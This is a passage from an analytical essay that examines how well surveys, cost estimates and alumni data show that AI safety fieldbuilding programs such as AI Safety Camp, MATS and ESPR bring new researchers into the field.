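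Open Philanthropy cautions that these answers may be unreliable, because respondents may want to seem to have always been sympathetic to the ideas, or may project their present beliefs onto their younger selves. Even allowing for this, the answers made Rose meaningfully more favorable to high-school outreach. His colleague Zabel had already leaned that way. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Buck, 2020) argued, just as the survey was starting, that effective altruists were too pessimistic about such outreach, and credited several of its points to Zabel.

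Another problem with the inference is that nearly everyone who answered had found the ideas without a school program and had gone on to do or plan longtermist work. Hearing the ideas at 16 rather than 20 would have started them sooner and perhaps led them to a better choice of degree, but it could not have added them to the field, because they were already in it or on their way. A camp adds people only if it draws in talented teenagers who would otherwise never hear of AI safety, or would hear of it and not care. The survey included none of them, nor anyone who met the ideas at 15 and was put off for good.

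### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023, but the main results came out only in March 2026. Bergal (2026) included them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, where she argues that more people should do fieldbuilding, which she calls capacity-building. She works on the 11-person team that makes these grants and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

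The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. They included staff of AI companies and of research, policy and fieldbuilding organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They were asked to list, unprompted, the four most important influences on their current career path. Bergal then sorted the answers into categories, a process she describes as somewhat subjective. The table shows some of the more common answers, including every camp, workshop series, bootcamp and research fellowship on her list.

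| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the MLAB and REMIX bootcamps. SERI MATS is the former name of MATS, and the Atlas Fellowship was a program for high-school students.

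Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours, one of the organizations named most often, cites the figure as "over 60%" to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without fieldbuilding. The sample included people who had not yet entered the field, and Bergal calls her team's method of finding respondents ad hoc, so 80,000 Hours' description of them as several hundred people in the field could wrongly suggest a cross-section.

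The 60% is a share of people, not a share of credit. If all respondents listed four influences and 60% of them listed exactly one funded program, funded programs would make up 15% of the influences listed. The true share is higher because some people named several, but Bergal doesn't report it.

Immersive programs contribute little to the headline figure of 60%. The five in the table received 33 mentions in total, so at most 33 people, or 10% of respondents, named any of them. Most of the 60% comes from university groups, 80,000 Hours and conferences, so the survey is better evidence for those than for a bootcamp.

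Bergal warns that some respondents came to her team through fieldbuilding organizations. This could seriously bias the results. If a bootcamp passes on the names of its most successful alumni and they then name the bootcamp as an influence, its score depends partly on how many names it passed on. Respondents also knew who was asking and may have had funded programs in mind. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she does not explain how. She also does not give a response rate.

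### Why six or seven mentions cannot rank programs

ESPR received seven mentions in the table and MATS six, and a difference of one person is too small to show that ESPR did better. If each of the 13 mentions were equally likely to go to either program, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen about a quarter of the time.

The uncertainty about each program's share is also large. Seven mentions out of 329 is 2.1%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%, or three to 14 people. A reader of the 2020 results similarly calculated a range of 2.1% to 7.7% for a figure of 4%. These intervals assume a random sample. When a sample is gathered partly through the programs' own networks, the real uncertainty is greater by an amount that no formula gives. Chance is very unlikely to explain much larger gaps, such as 82 mentions to seven, but bias in who was invited could.

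Another reader of the 2020 results pointed out that the data could support more statistical analysis than Rose attempted, because each person had rated many items. That is true of the ratings, but more analysis would not help with a program that only six people named.

More respondents would reduce the noise, but a count would still not measure how good a program is. It also depends on how many people attended, how long ago, and how much the organizers spent. Take two invented programs that seven people name:

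| | Summer camp | Workshop series |
|---|---|---|
| People who named it | 7 | 7 |
| Alumni old enough to have started a career | 100 | 600 |
| Mentions per 100 such alumni | 7 | 1.2 |
| Total spending | $2.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Spending per mention | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The camp looks about six times as good per alumnus, but the workshops look better per dollar. Neither of the last two rows is a cost per researcher, because the survey would have reached only some of the alumni in the field, and people who named a program as an influence might have entered the field without it. Bergal published the counts without alumni numbers or costs, so even this rough calculation requires data from other sources.

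The results for the real programs in the table depend heavily on how old the participants or the program were. Most of the students who attended ESPR shortly before 2023 were still at school or university at the time of the survey. For a camp with only about 30 students a year, it is promising that seven people ranked it among their four main influences. MATS had only recently started, so its six mentions come from its earliest cohorts and have little bearing on the much larger program it later became. Bergal says that the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022 and should not be treated as current evidence.

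CFAR was in the second tier in 2020 but was missing from the 2023 list, which included influences with as few as five mentions. This may be because the pandemic interrupted in-person workshops during the years the survey covered best, which is a simpler explanation than the workshops having become less useful.

### The career stories

Bergal could not publish what respondents wrote, so she asked several people she considers to be doing high-impact work how they came to do it. The post contains nine of their stories. Most are summaries by Claude, an AI model, followed by the person's own account of what mattered. She says the stories are somewhat cherry-picked. At least five of the nine people are knowledgeable but hardly independent, because they worked for Coefficient Giving or had worked for an organization it funded.

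One-off workshops are much more prominent in these stories than in the counts. Two people mention Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, and two others mention Impact Generator, a small series of workshops held in the San Francisco Bay Area the same year. Neither is on the list of common influences. This may be because small events can have a large effect on a few people but reach too few to be mentioned often. It could also be because Bergal chose the stories partly for being striking.

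Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, is the closest to a convert. He was already involved in effective altruism when he was invited to Icecone, and he left persuaded that AI safety was important and that he should do something about it. He recalls that the organizers spent an "absurd" amount per attendee, which he took as a sign that they thought it was worth getting him in particular to think about the subject. If the spending helped persuade him, a cheaper version might have worked less well. An evaluator would need to know what Icecone cost and how many other attendees reacted the same way.

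Before Icecone, Ryan Kidd had already helped run a university group, completed an introductory course on AI safety and joined the pilot of MATS. Icecone brought him from Australia to Berkeley, where he met researchers, funders and future colleagues, and he says it empowered him to expand MATS, which he now directs. He ranks the workshop third among his influences, after his university group and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He was clearly on his way into the field already, so the workshop contributed to what he did there. If it helped MATS grow, that could be worth far more than one additional researcher, but a count of people entering the field would not reflect it.

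Chance plays a large part in some accounts. Max Nadeau went to the Impact Generator workshop expecting to spend three days in the Bay Area. Someone he talked to there offered him a teaching post at Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship and eventually to a job at Coefficient Giving. He describes the workshop as random and says it greatly accelerated his career. He had worried about advanced AI since high school, and he credits the AI safety community at Harvard with showing him that people were already working on the problem.

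Marius Hobbhahn had been doing AI safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in early 2023. He is sure that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS, because the program gave him time to develop a research agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, attended ESPR at 17 or 18, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and formed ties to the community. But he had found LessWrong at 14, and he still expected to go into finance until well into university. He nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm before deciding to spend a year on AI safety internships.

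Nanda would presumably count toward the totals for ESPR, his university group and 80,000 Hours, whose adviser helped him see what the work was like. He may have needed all three, in which case each could truthfully say that he would not have entered the field without it, and adding up their claims would count him three times. Gabriel Wu also credits more than one program. Students in Harvard's AI safety group kept urging him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend REMIX, and REMIX introduced him to the people around Redwood, where he then applied for an internship. A funder that treats university groups and bootcamps as competing options would miss that the groups were supplying participants to the bootcamps.

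None of the nine describes going from knowing nothing about these ideas to a career through a single workshop. Bergal speculates from anecdotes that in-person programs often lead people to take a change of career seriously after following the subject from a distance for a while. The stories fit that guess well. If she is right, a workshop's results depend heavily on whether it can find people who are already interested but undecided.

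### Do these programs reliably change careers?

Bergal draws the strong conclusion from the surveys and stories that "easy-to-execute interventions" reliably influence careers in substantial ways. She contrasts this with the view that career choices are too chaotic for deliberate efforts to make much difference. Her evidence is fairly good on the narrower question of whether such efforts can make much difference. Respondents could have named anything, including a partner or their own curiosity, and 60% named something that her team funded. Gratitude and how respondents were selected could explain part of this, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

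The word "reliably" is harder to defend. It concerns the share of a program's participants who change course as a result, and estimating that share requires knowing what happened to the participants. The surveys show only how many people with promising careers remember a program as important. If seven people name a workshop, it could have changed seven of its ten participants or seven of its thousand. CFAR's survey of its alumni was much cruder, but it did have this denominator.

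Rose acknowledged in 2020 that the survey mainly collected data about success stories, with very little about people who had started toward longtermist work and then left, or who might have started under different conditions. He expected it to reveal less about whether an influence repels people, because anyone it had wholly repelled would not have been in the sample. This directly affects the finding that harm was rare, since a workshop could put off two capable people for each one it recruits and still receive only praise.

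A funder that studies the effects of its own grants also has a stake in the results. So do respondents who hope for future grants, and in 2020 they could not answer anonymously. Rose and Bergal reported these weaknesses themselves, and Rose described the results as one input among many in grantmaking. Bergal relies on the surveys more heavily, along with the argument that recruiting someone as talented as oneself can multiply one's impact.

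In an appendix, she discusses how fieldbuilding can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or empowering people who make the field worse. She counts among the substantial negatives the conduct of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes. Seven people in the 2023 survey named FTX's foundation as a top influence, the same number as named ESPR. The question was about influence on a person's own career, so an organization could do great damage elsewhere without losing mentions. She judges that the good has outweighed the bad, but calls this a personal best guess based on an overall view of the field's work.

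In the comments, a critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were loosely a result of earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk, and that counting them would probably make such recruitment strongly harmful so far, because they sped up AI development. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits the same way, including the existence of a movement with a long record of taking the risks seriously. He still thought it plausible that the total was negative. Bergal agreed that harms and benefits should be counted equally broadly, but she was more optimistic about the total. She doubted that the companies' head start had taken away much useful preparation time, and she expected fieldbuilding to have little effect on AI progress now that so many others are investing in it. The surveys only covered what influenced individual careers, so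 they can't settle this dispute.

Another commenter asked whether new recruits would have time to matter if transformative AI might arrive soon. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, had started doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. She conceded that short timelines count somewhat against programs for high-school students. The 2020 respondents took longer by a different measure: two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to coming to the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers. On that schedule, a university student who first hears of AI safety at a workshop in late 2026 would come to a funder's attention between 2028 and 2030, and a 16-year-old at a summer camp would probably take longer.

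## AI Safety Camp and the estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams on research projects, was about to run out of money and made a public appeal for funding. The appeal included a preliminary estimate from Arb Research, a consultancy the camp had hired to assess its impact, that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The funder surveys did not estimate this cost, and few programs have published a comparable figure.

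The estimate is for a part-time program that now runs entirely online, so it may not fully apply to a residential camp.

### From ten days in person to three months online

Linda Linsefors started the camp, and Remmelt Ellen has organized or advised every edition up to the tenth. Twenty people attended the first edition, held in Gran Canaria over ten days in April 2018. According to AI Safety Camp, the aim was to get aspiring researchers started on concrete work that could lead to published papers, at a time when few experts were available to train them.

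Since 2023, anyone with some research experience has been able to apply to lead a project. The organizers help these research leads turn their ideas into plans, and each lead then interviews applicants and picks a team. Leads have to take an active part in the project but need not be mentors. Teams work from mid-January to mid-April alongside a degree or a job. A member of one past team estimated the work at about ten hours a week.

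AI Safety Camp's own statistics show how the format changed:

| Edition | Format | Participants | Cost per participant | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 2018) | In person | 20 | €579 | 4.75 |
| 2 (October 2018) | In person | 27 | €547 | 4.76 |
| 3 (April–May 2019) | In person | 28 | €750 | 4.46 |
| 4 (May 2020) | Remote | 24 | $465 | 3.83 |
| 5 (January–May 2021) | Remote | 22 | $463 | 4.16 |
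| 6 (January–June 2022) | Remote | 45 | $67 | 4.16 |
| 7 (October 2022) | In person, by invitation | 11 | about $2,000 | no form |
| 8 (January–June 2023) | Remote | 65 | $383 | 3.88 |
| 9 (January–April 2024) | Remote | 122 | $770 | 4.05 |

The last two participant counts leave out research leads. The tenth and eleventh editions were also remote.

When Arb began its work, the camp had finished eight editions, and 86 of their 242 participants (36%) had attended in person. The alumni record therefore mixes two different programs. Participants in the early residential camps were clearly happier with them, although the camp reworded the question in 2020. Everyone at the first camp filled in the feedback form, compared with 44 people in the ninth edition. If dissatisfied people were less likely to answer, the real gap is wider than the table shows.

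Remote participants also became less likely to say they would contact someone outside their own team for help, with the average falling from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2024. This could matter for careers, since several people in Bergal's career stories owed their next step to someone they had met at an in-person event. But satisfaction and contacts are weak proxies for careers. In its late 2023 funding case, AI Safety Camp said Arb would compare the impact of the two formats to help the organizers decide whether to restart the in-person version.

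### The calculation

Arb was to survey and interview alumni. One of the organizers explained the cost figure in a comment thread, *Nevertheless, AISC is probably about ~50x cheaper than MATS*. The calculation takes a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, assumes 100 participants a year and has 5% to 10% of them becoming researchers because of the camp. This gives four possible costs per new researcher:

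| Yearly budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 covers only the two middle values. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000, so the highest value is ten times the lowest, compared with two and a half times in the published range.

The two middle values also pair the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing would make sense if the extra $240,000 doubled the success rate, but the calculation gives no reason to think it would. Even if it did, the five additional researchers would cost $48,000 each, well above the published range. If the budget made no difference to the success rate, a donor to the $300,000 version could expect to pay $30,000 to $60,000 per researcher.

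The budgets were plans for future camps, and the organizers described two versions in their funding case. The cheap version would cost $58,000, nearly all to pay two organizers for four months. It included no stipends for participants and no continuous support for teams after their projects started. The normal version would cost $313,000, with three organizers for six months and $185,000 in stipends. The cheap version might not succeed as often as past camps, most of which offered more support.

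The costs look realistic. The camp spent about $94,000 on its ninth edition, almost all of it on stipends, while Linsefors and Ellen volunteered. At a success rate of 5% to 10%, the edition's 122 team members would include six to 12 new researchers, at a cost of $8,000 to $15,000 each. Paying the two organizers for four months at the camp's rate of $7,000 a month would bring the total to about $150,000 and the cost per researcher to between $12,000 and $25,000. This is close to the published range and includes every cost except the participants' unpaid time.

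The success rate is much less certain. A rate of 5% to 10% would mean 12 to 24 of the 242 participants in the first eight editions. Removing six people would raise the cost per researcher by a third if the count were 24, and double it if the count were 12. The rate also relies heavily on formats the camp no longer uses, because nearly three quarters of those participants attended before the eighth edition introduced research leads.

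The same method gives a rough figure for a residential camp. The 2019 Madrid camp cost about €21,000 for 28 people, excluding organizers' pay. Paying two organizers for four months would bring the total to roughly $80,000. At a success rate of 5% to 10%, the cost would be $29,000 to $57,000 per researcher, about the same as for the $300,000 online version. A residential camp would need a success rate well above 10% to match the low end of the published range. Meeting in person might raise the rate that much, but the satisfaction scores don't measure whether it does.

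### People who were already interested

The published claim is that the camp "creates" researchers, meaning people who would not have entered the field without it. Holton and Yagudin, who carried out the assessment, themselves raised the main objection, which is that participants already cared about AI safety when they arrived. If half of the people credited to the camp would have entered the field anyway, the range becomes $24,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher. If four fifths would have, it becomes $60,000 to $150,000.

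The camp's own list of jobs offers a rough check. In early 2025, AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for its eleventh edition listed 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organizations among its alumni. Roughly 370 people had taken part by then, so the placement rate was about 12%. For 5% to 10% of participants to have entered the field only because of the camp, it would have to be responsible for about 40% to 85% of those placements. That is a lot to credit to one part-time program, though the list is probably incomplete. It leaves out many doctoral students and independent researchers, and Ellen had earlier overlooked several alumni at Apollo Research.

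Linsefors reasonably argues that the camp should do better on this point than more selective programs. It has a lower admissions bar than MATS, so it takes people whom prestigious programs miss, some of whom later attend MATS. In the ninth edition, research leads accepted 156 of about 240 applicants. Because the camp accepts most applicants, its selection can't explain much of its alumni's success. But applicants still select themselves, and someone who spends ten hours a week working on AI safety, often for no pay, probably has other plans for getting into the field.

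Alumni who commented on the fundraiser described both entry and acceleration:

a. JJ Hepburn, who attended the Madrid camp, thought it had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months.

b. Ariel Gil, whose project became the AI Standards Lab, guessed that he would otherwise have been employed full-time in the field at least a year later.

c. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo, thought it likely that he would have been employed in AI safety a year or more later without the camp, and plausible that he never would have been.

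d. Kai Williams called the camp an entry into AI safety that he did not think he would otherwise have had.

These people were responding to an appeal to save a program they liked, so they are far from a random sample. Even so, three of the four mainly describe gaining about a year. If that is typical of the camp's successes, counting each one as a whole new career considerably overstates the camp's effect.

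Overlap with other programs also complicates the estimate. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, but he had earlier taken part in the 2021–22 camp, which he says influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. The camp lists two Apollo founders among its alumni. Hobbhahn thought the camp had less impact on him than MATS did, but he supported it because he guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. An organizer took this to mean the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 for the camp and, by the organizer's guess, around $50,000 for MATS. The difference in cost per participant doesn't show which program costs less per researcher.

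People also disagree about which alumni should count. The camp's list includes a job at OpenAI, although the organizers consider such positions net negative. Ellen told a prospective donor that alumni going to work at OpenAI and DeepMind was a reason not to give. A donor who wants more researchers at those companies would count the same careers in the camp's favor.

### An assessor with ties to the camp

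The camp paid for the assessment, and this led to an argument in the comments on its January 2024 appeal. One commenter said people very rarely make strongly negative public statements about those who pay them, even if they aim to be independent. Linsefors replied that this was a one-off job and that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs. The commenter thought this helped only a little, because a consultancy has other clients and people feel indebted to whoever pays them.

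Ellen agreed the concern was valid. He said that Gavin, one of Arb's staff, had stood back and made Sam Holton the main evaluator because Holton had no connection to the camp. Misha Yagudin, however, had taken part in early editions. The camp also lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of camp conversations and counts two of Arb's founders as alumni. Ellen himself advised taking the report with a grain of salt and looking for unsound premises.

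None of this shows that Arb inflated the success rate. Arb stated the main weakness of its estimate, which a consultancy that only wanted to please its client could have left out. The ties matter most where Arb had to use judgment, especially in deciding which alumni owed their careers to the camp.

Another critic objected to counting researchers at all, on the grounds that a few people produce most of the valuable research. He would rather have counted the work that recent alumni went on to do. Linsefors agreed that this was worth considering, although it would take much more effort. She had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how important the camp had been to them, but she was unsure how successful they would have been without it.

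### Why the usual funders declined

The crisis began when FTX collapsed in late 2022. FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants, and the organizers froze $255,000 in case the bankrupt company's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 they also had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was earmarked for stipends, so Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

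Habryka, who had approved money for the camp in 2019 despite his doubts, evaluated it again for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He felt good about the fund's past grants to the camp, but he was unexcited about almost all the proposed projects and research leads for the upcoming edition. He thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He expected less of camps after 2021, so he did not want to judge the new one by the record of the old ones, as he thought Arb's report did.

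This is a serious objection to the cost estimate, which applies the success rate of past camps to future ones. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion and that the camp deliberately accepts a broad range of projects. She requires a plausible account of how a project could reduce the risks from AI, but otherwise lets people follow their own ideas. She also pointed out that Habryka turned against funding the camp just as money for AI safety became scarce. The dispute was about the quality of the projects, but Linsefors says most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn. Better career data on the new format could resolve the dispute.

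The organizers said they had not applied to an Open Philanthropy grant program because none suited the camp. In early 2023, they unsuccessfully asked Open Philanthropy to replace the frozen FTX money. Ellen also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy's support for AI companies had hurt the camp's chances.

Other potential donors had doubts about the camp's scope, which did not depend on whether a new researcher cost $12,000 or $60,000. Ellen favors projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and Austin Chen, who made a small donation in 2025, was reluctant to give much more partly for that reason. In the forum discussion of the camp's eleventh edition, someone suggested letting donors fund only certain kinds of project. The organizers resisted, mainly because more than half of their time goes into communication and logistics that all the teams share.

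Private donors kept the camp going. In April 2024, AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* announced that the campaign had raised just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more edition. For the tenth edition, the camp raised $65,500 on the funding site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individual grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which did not award a main grant. Its feedback was partly enthusiastic, but the fund had about 100 projects to consider and less money to give.

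By 2025 the organizers were making a more modest case, arguing that the camp should be kept running cheaply because restarting it later would cost more. They acknowledged that many programs now trained newcomers and that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to money for salaries and to management. These changes make replacement a bigger concern than it was in 2018.

AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. In January, Ellen's proposal *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 for the next edition, and had raised nothing on Manifund with 41 days left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had by then agreed to match donations up to $90,000 until the end of March. The proposal put the basic cost of an edition at up to $126,000, covering organizers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing power. At that cost,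 with 100 participants and the same success rates, each new researcher would cost about $13,000 to $25,000.

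## MATS: alumni surveys and tracked careers

Some of AI Safety Camp's alumni go on to MATS, which is more selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and around 120 received offers, or about one in 18. MATS is better documented than most programs, with two alumni surveys, several counts of where alumni work and many accounts by alumni.

MATS only loosely resembles a short residential program. As at a bootcamp, most fellows work full-time in shared offices, and MATS pays for their housing and meals. But they stay for about three months, earn a stipend and do research under a mentor instead of attending classes. A high placement rate at MATS is therefore weak evidence that a ten-day camp could achieve one.

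### Mentors and selection

MATS builds each cohort around its mentors, most of whom work at AI companies and safety organizations. The mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, called mentors the program's main client in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), a professional evaluator's audit of 17 programs.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS first had a language model remove applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and score the rest. For empirical research, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Its selection effect has probably grown since then, because a program that takes one applicant in 18 can fill its places with people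 who would do well almost anywhere.

### The 2024 survey and the people who did not answer

MATS published its first large alumni survey in 2024, covering the cohorts from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or preventing harm from systems that do not. Another 29% did alignment research independently, so MATS counted 78% as working on alignment.

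A funder might want to treat these two groups differently. An independent researcher may have a generous grant and a clear plan, or may be living on savings while looking for a job. If only jobs and internships count, the placement rate among respondents is 49%.

Non-response creates more uncertainty than the definition does. The answers of the 46% put limits on the placement rate for all alumni, but the limits are far apart:

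| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39% (half the rate among respondents) | 57% |
| 78% (the same rate as respondents) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely, because some non-respondents were surely doing alignment research and others had surely left it. Later figures from MATS suggest that the true share is in the upper part of the range. In its announcement for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. Its more recent figure, 75%, covers everyone who finished before 2026. These figures include later cohorts and security work, so they cannot confirm the 78%, but they would be surprising if most non-respondents had left the field.

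MATS has not always stated the limits of these figures. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post, gives "about 80% of alumni" without saying that the figure covers only those who finished before 2025. The difference is small, but it matters when comparing MATS with a program that counts its newest graduates, who have had less time to find a job.

### What alumni said about the counterfactual

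According to Kidd, 78% of survey respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (The placement rate is also 78%, by coincidence.) Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These three figures add up to 102%, so they must overlap or have different denominators.

Thomas-Walters criticizes MATS for combining "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" means 75%, then the share of respondents who would owe their publication to MATS ranges from about 20%, if all of the 78% answered "possibly", to nearly 60%, if they all answered "probably".

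The survey answers are about publications, so even precise ones wouldn't show how many researchers MATS added to the field. Fellows usually work on a topic close to their mentor's, so a particular paper might well not exist without MATS, but the same person might have written another paper elsewhere. A fellow could truthfully say that MATS was necessary for her publication even if she would have joined the field in the same month without it. Similarly, the answers about time measure how much sooner a paper appeared, not how much sooner the fellow entered the field.

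Thomas-Walters thinks the most significant survey result may be that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be crediting its program with outcomes that result from whom it selects.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but the stipend question can't show how large the selection effect is. Someone may be willing to work unpaid to enter the field and still fail to find a mentor. Free housing and food also make an unpaid place much easier to accept. In an earlier MATS survey, 35% of alumni said they would have come for free, but they already knew how useful the program had been to them. Some explained that they had savings or a job to return to. Based on that survey, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24,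 which paid for about 18 more fellows.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its fellows a better question: what would they most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist? In response, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said taking classes. Gratitude and hindsight had less chance to influence these answers because the fellows had barely begun the program.

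So up to 37% expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS. They would still have needed to find a paid job in the field later, and MATS may have helped with that. The answers also don't show whether the people who expected to be in a software job or a classroom would have moved into AI safety a year later. The counterfactual share could therefore be well above or well below 63%.

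### Acceleration as the goal

Kidd thinks critics judge MATS by the wrong standard. In a reply to Arb Research, he said MATS focuses more on accelerating researchers than on converting people to AI safety, because researchers take a long time to develop and many people drop out. He said junior researchers often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. Without MATS, he argues, they would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope a mentor answered their emails. He also argues that organizations would still struggle to grow, even with more money.

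He also argues that the strongest applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a safety organization. MATS does seem to have been their best option at the time, but that doesn't show how much time it saved them. It could be the best option both for someone two years away from a job offer and for someone one interview away, who would gain very little time.

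If acceleration is the goal, the most useful number would be how many months sooner alumni started their first job in the field. Thomas-Walters points out that the time alumni take to start that job is observable, and that MATS could compare it with the time taken by people who did not attend. Kidd has said that an updated impact analysis is under way, but he opposes randomizing admission, partly because mentors want to choose the best fellows.

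### The 2025 survey

The next survey dates from the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. MATS (2026), an unsigned study of how the program selects fellows, analyzes them. MATS staff or someone working with them almost certainly wrote the study, because it uses internal application data and mentors' evaluations and was meant to guide selection for the autumn 2026 cohort.

The analysis breaks down results for 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onward. It lists 83% to 100% of each cohort, and about 95% overall, as working at an AI safety organization. It also lists 50% to 100% of each cohort, and about 81% overall, as working at a frontier lab, a company building the most advanced AI systems. At least three quarters of the respondents would have to be in both categories. The categories may have been broad enough for one employer to fit both, or there may have been a coding error.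 Either way, the table can't show how many alumni work at AI companies.

The written conclusions do not match the tables either. They give the share of respondents at safety organizations as "50–80%+", well below most of the tabulated figures. According to them, alumni also credited MATS with connections and a stronger resume more often than with skills, but research or technical skill was the most common single answer in the tables. It was named by 32 respondents, while 30 named a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Together, those three were named more than twice as often as skill. Skill makes a fellow a better researcher, whereas a resume line or a reference may mainly help her get a job ahead of another applicant.

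Of the 106 respondents, 33 were from the eighth cohort. The tenth cohort ran in summer 2026, so by MATS's numbering the eighth ran in summer 2025, around the time of the survey. Some of these respondents may still have been in the program or on its funded extension, so their employment shows little about where they would settle. Only 33% to 40% of the eighth cohort's respondents reported a publication, compared with at least 64% in every earlier cohort.

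If MATS sent the survey to all of the roughly 446 fellows it had counted by early 2026, about 28% answered. Since 95% of respondents had been placed, the share of all alumni who were placed could be anywhere from 26% to 99%. The second survey had more respondents and a higher headline figure than the first, but its bounds are even wider. The analysis sensibly describes the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

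### Clay's dataset of nine fellowships

Searching public career profiles doesn't require alumni to answer a survey. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had attended or were attending at least one of nine fellowships. MATS accounted for 218 of them and the GovAI fellowship, which focuses on AI governance, for 118. The other seven were ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS. Some are research programs like MATS, but Talos and Tarbell put more emphasis on placing people in jobs.

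Clay estimated that around 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged for himself who counted. When a reader asked about his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been eyeballing it. He reasonably calls the result directional.

His method still missed many alumni because it found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates make up a third to a half of the total. The true placement rate could be between 40% and 90% if he found half of the alumni, or between 27% and 93% if he found a third. One commenter noticed that the 218 MATS profiles were fewer than half of the 446 fellows MATS reported. The commenter suggested that people who had left the field might have dropped MATS from their profiles because new employers would not recognize it. Senior people in AI safety might also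 have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The first omission would make his placement rate too high, and the second would make it too low.

MATS could do much better with the same method because it knows the names of everyone who attended, whereas Clay had to start from people who publicized their connection to MATS.

Taken at face value, a rate of 80% across nine quite different programs makes it harder for any one program to credit its own design for its placements. The rate could mean that all nine work about equally well, that they all choose people who were likely to enter the field, or that Clay was generous in judging who counted. His data don't show which explanation is right. He calls the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway the "golden egg" and has asked for help estimating it.

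The dataset is more informative about how programs overlap. About 21% of the people in it had done at least one other fellowship. Among MATS participants, 15% had done another fellowship before MATS and 7% did one afterwards. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR (a part-time remote research program), nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA (a technical bootcamp). He probably missed some, since people are less likely to list a less competitive program once they have done a more prestigious one. Two programs could count each of these people as a success.

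### Whether founding stories show causation

MATS says about 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Some of these alumni may have co-founded the same startup, so there may be fewer than one startup for every ten alumni. Still, if even a few of these organizations exist because of MATS, they could matter more than all the placements combined.

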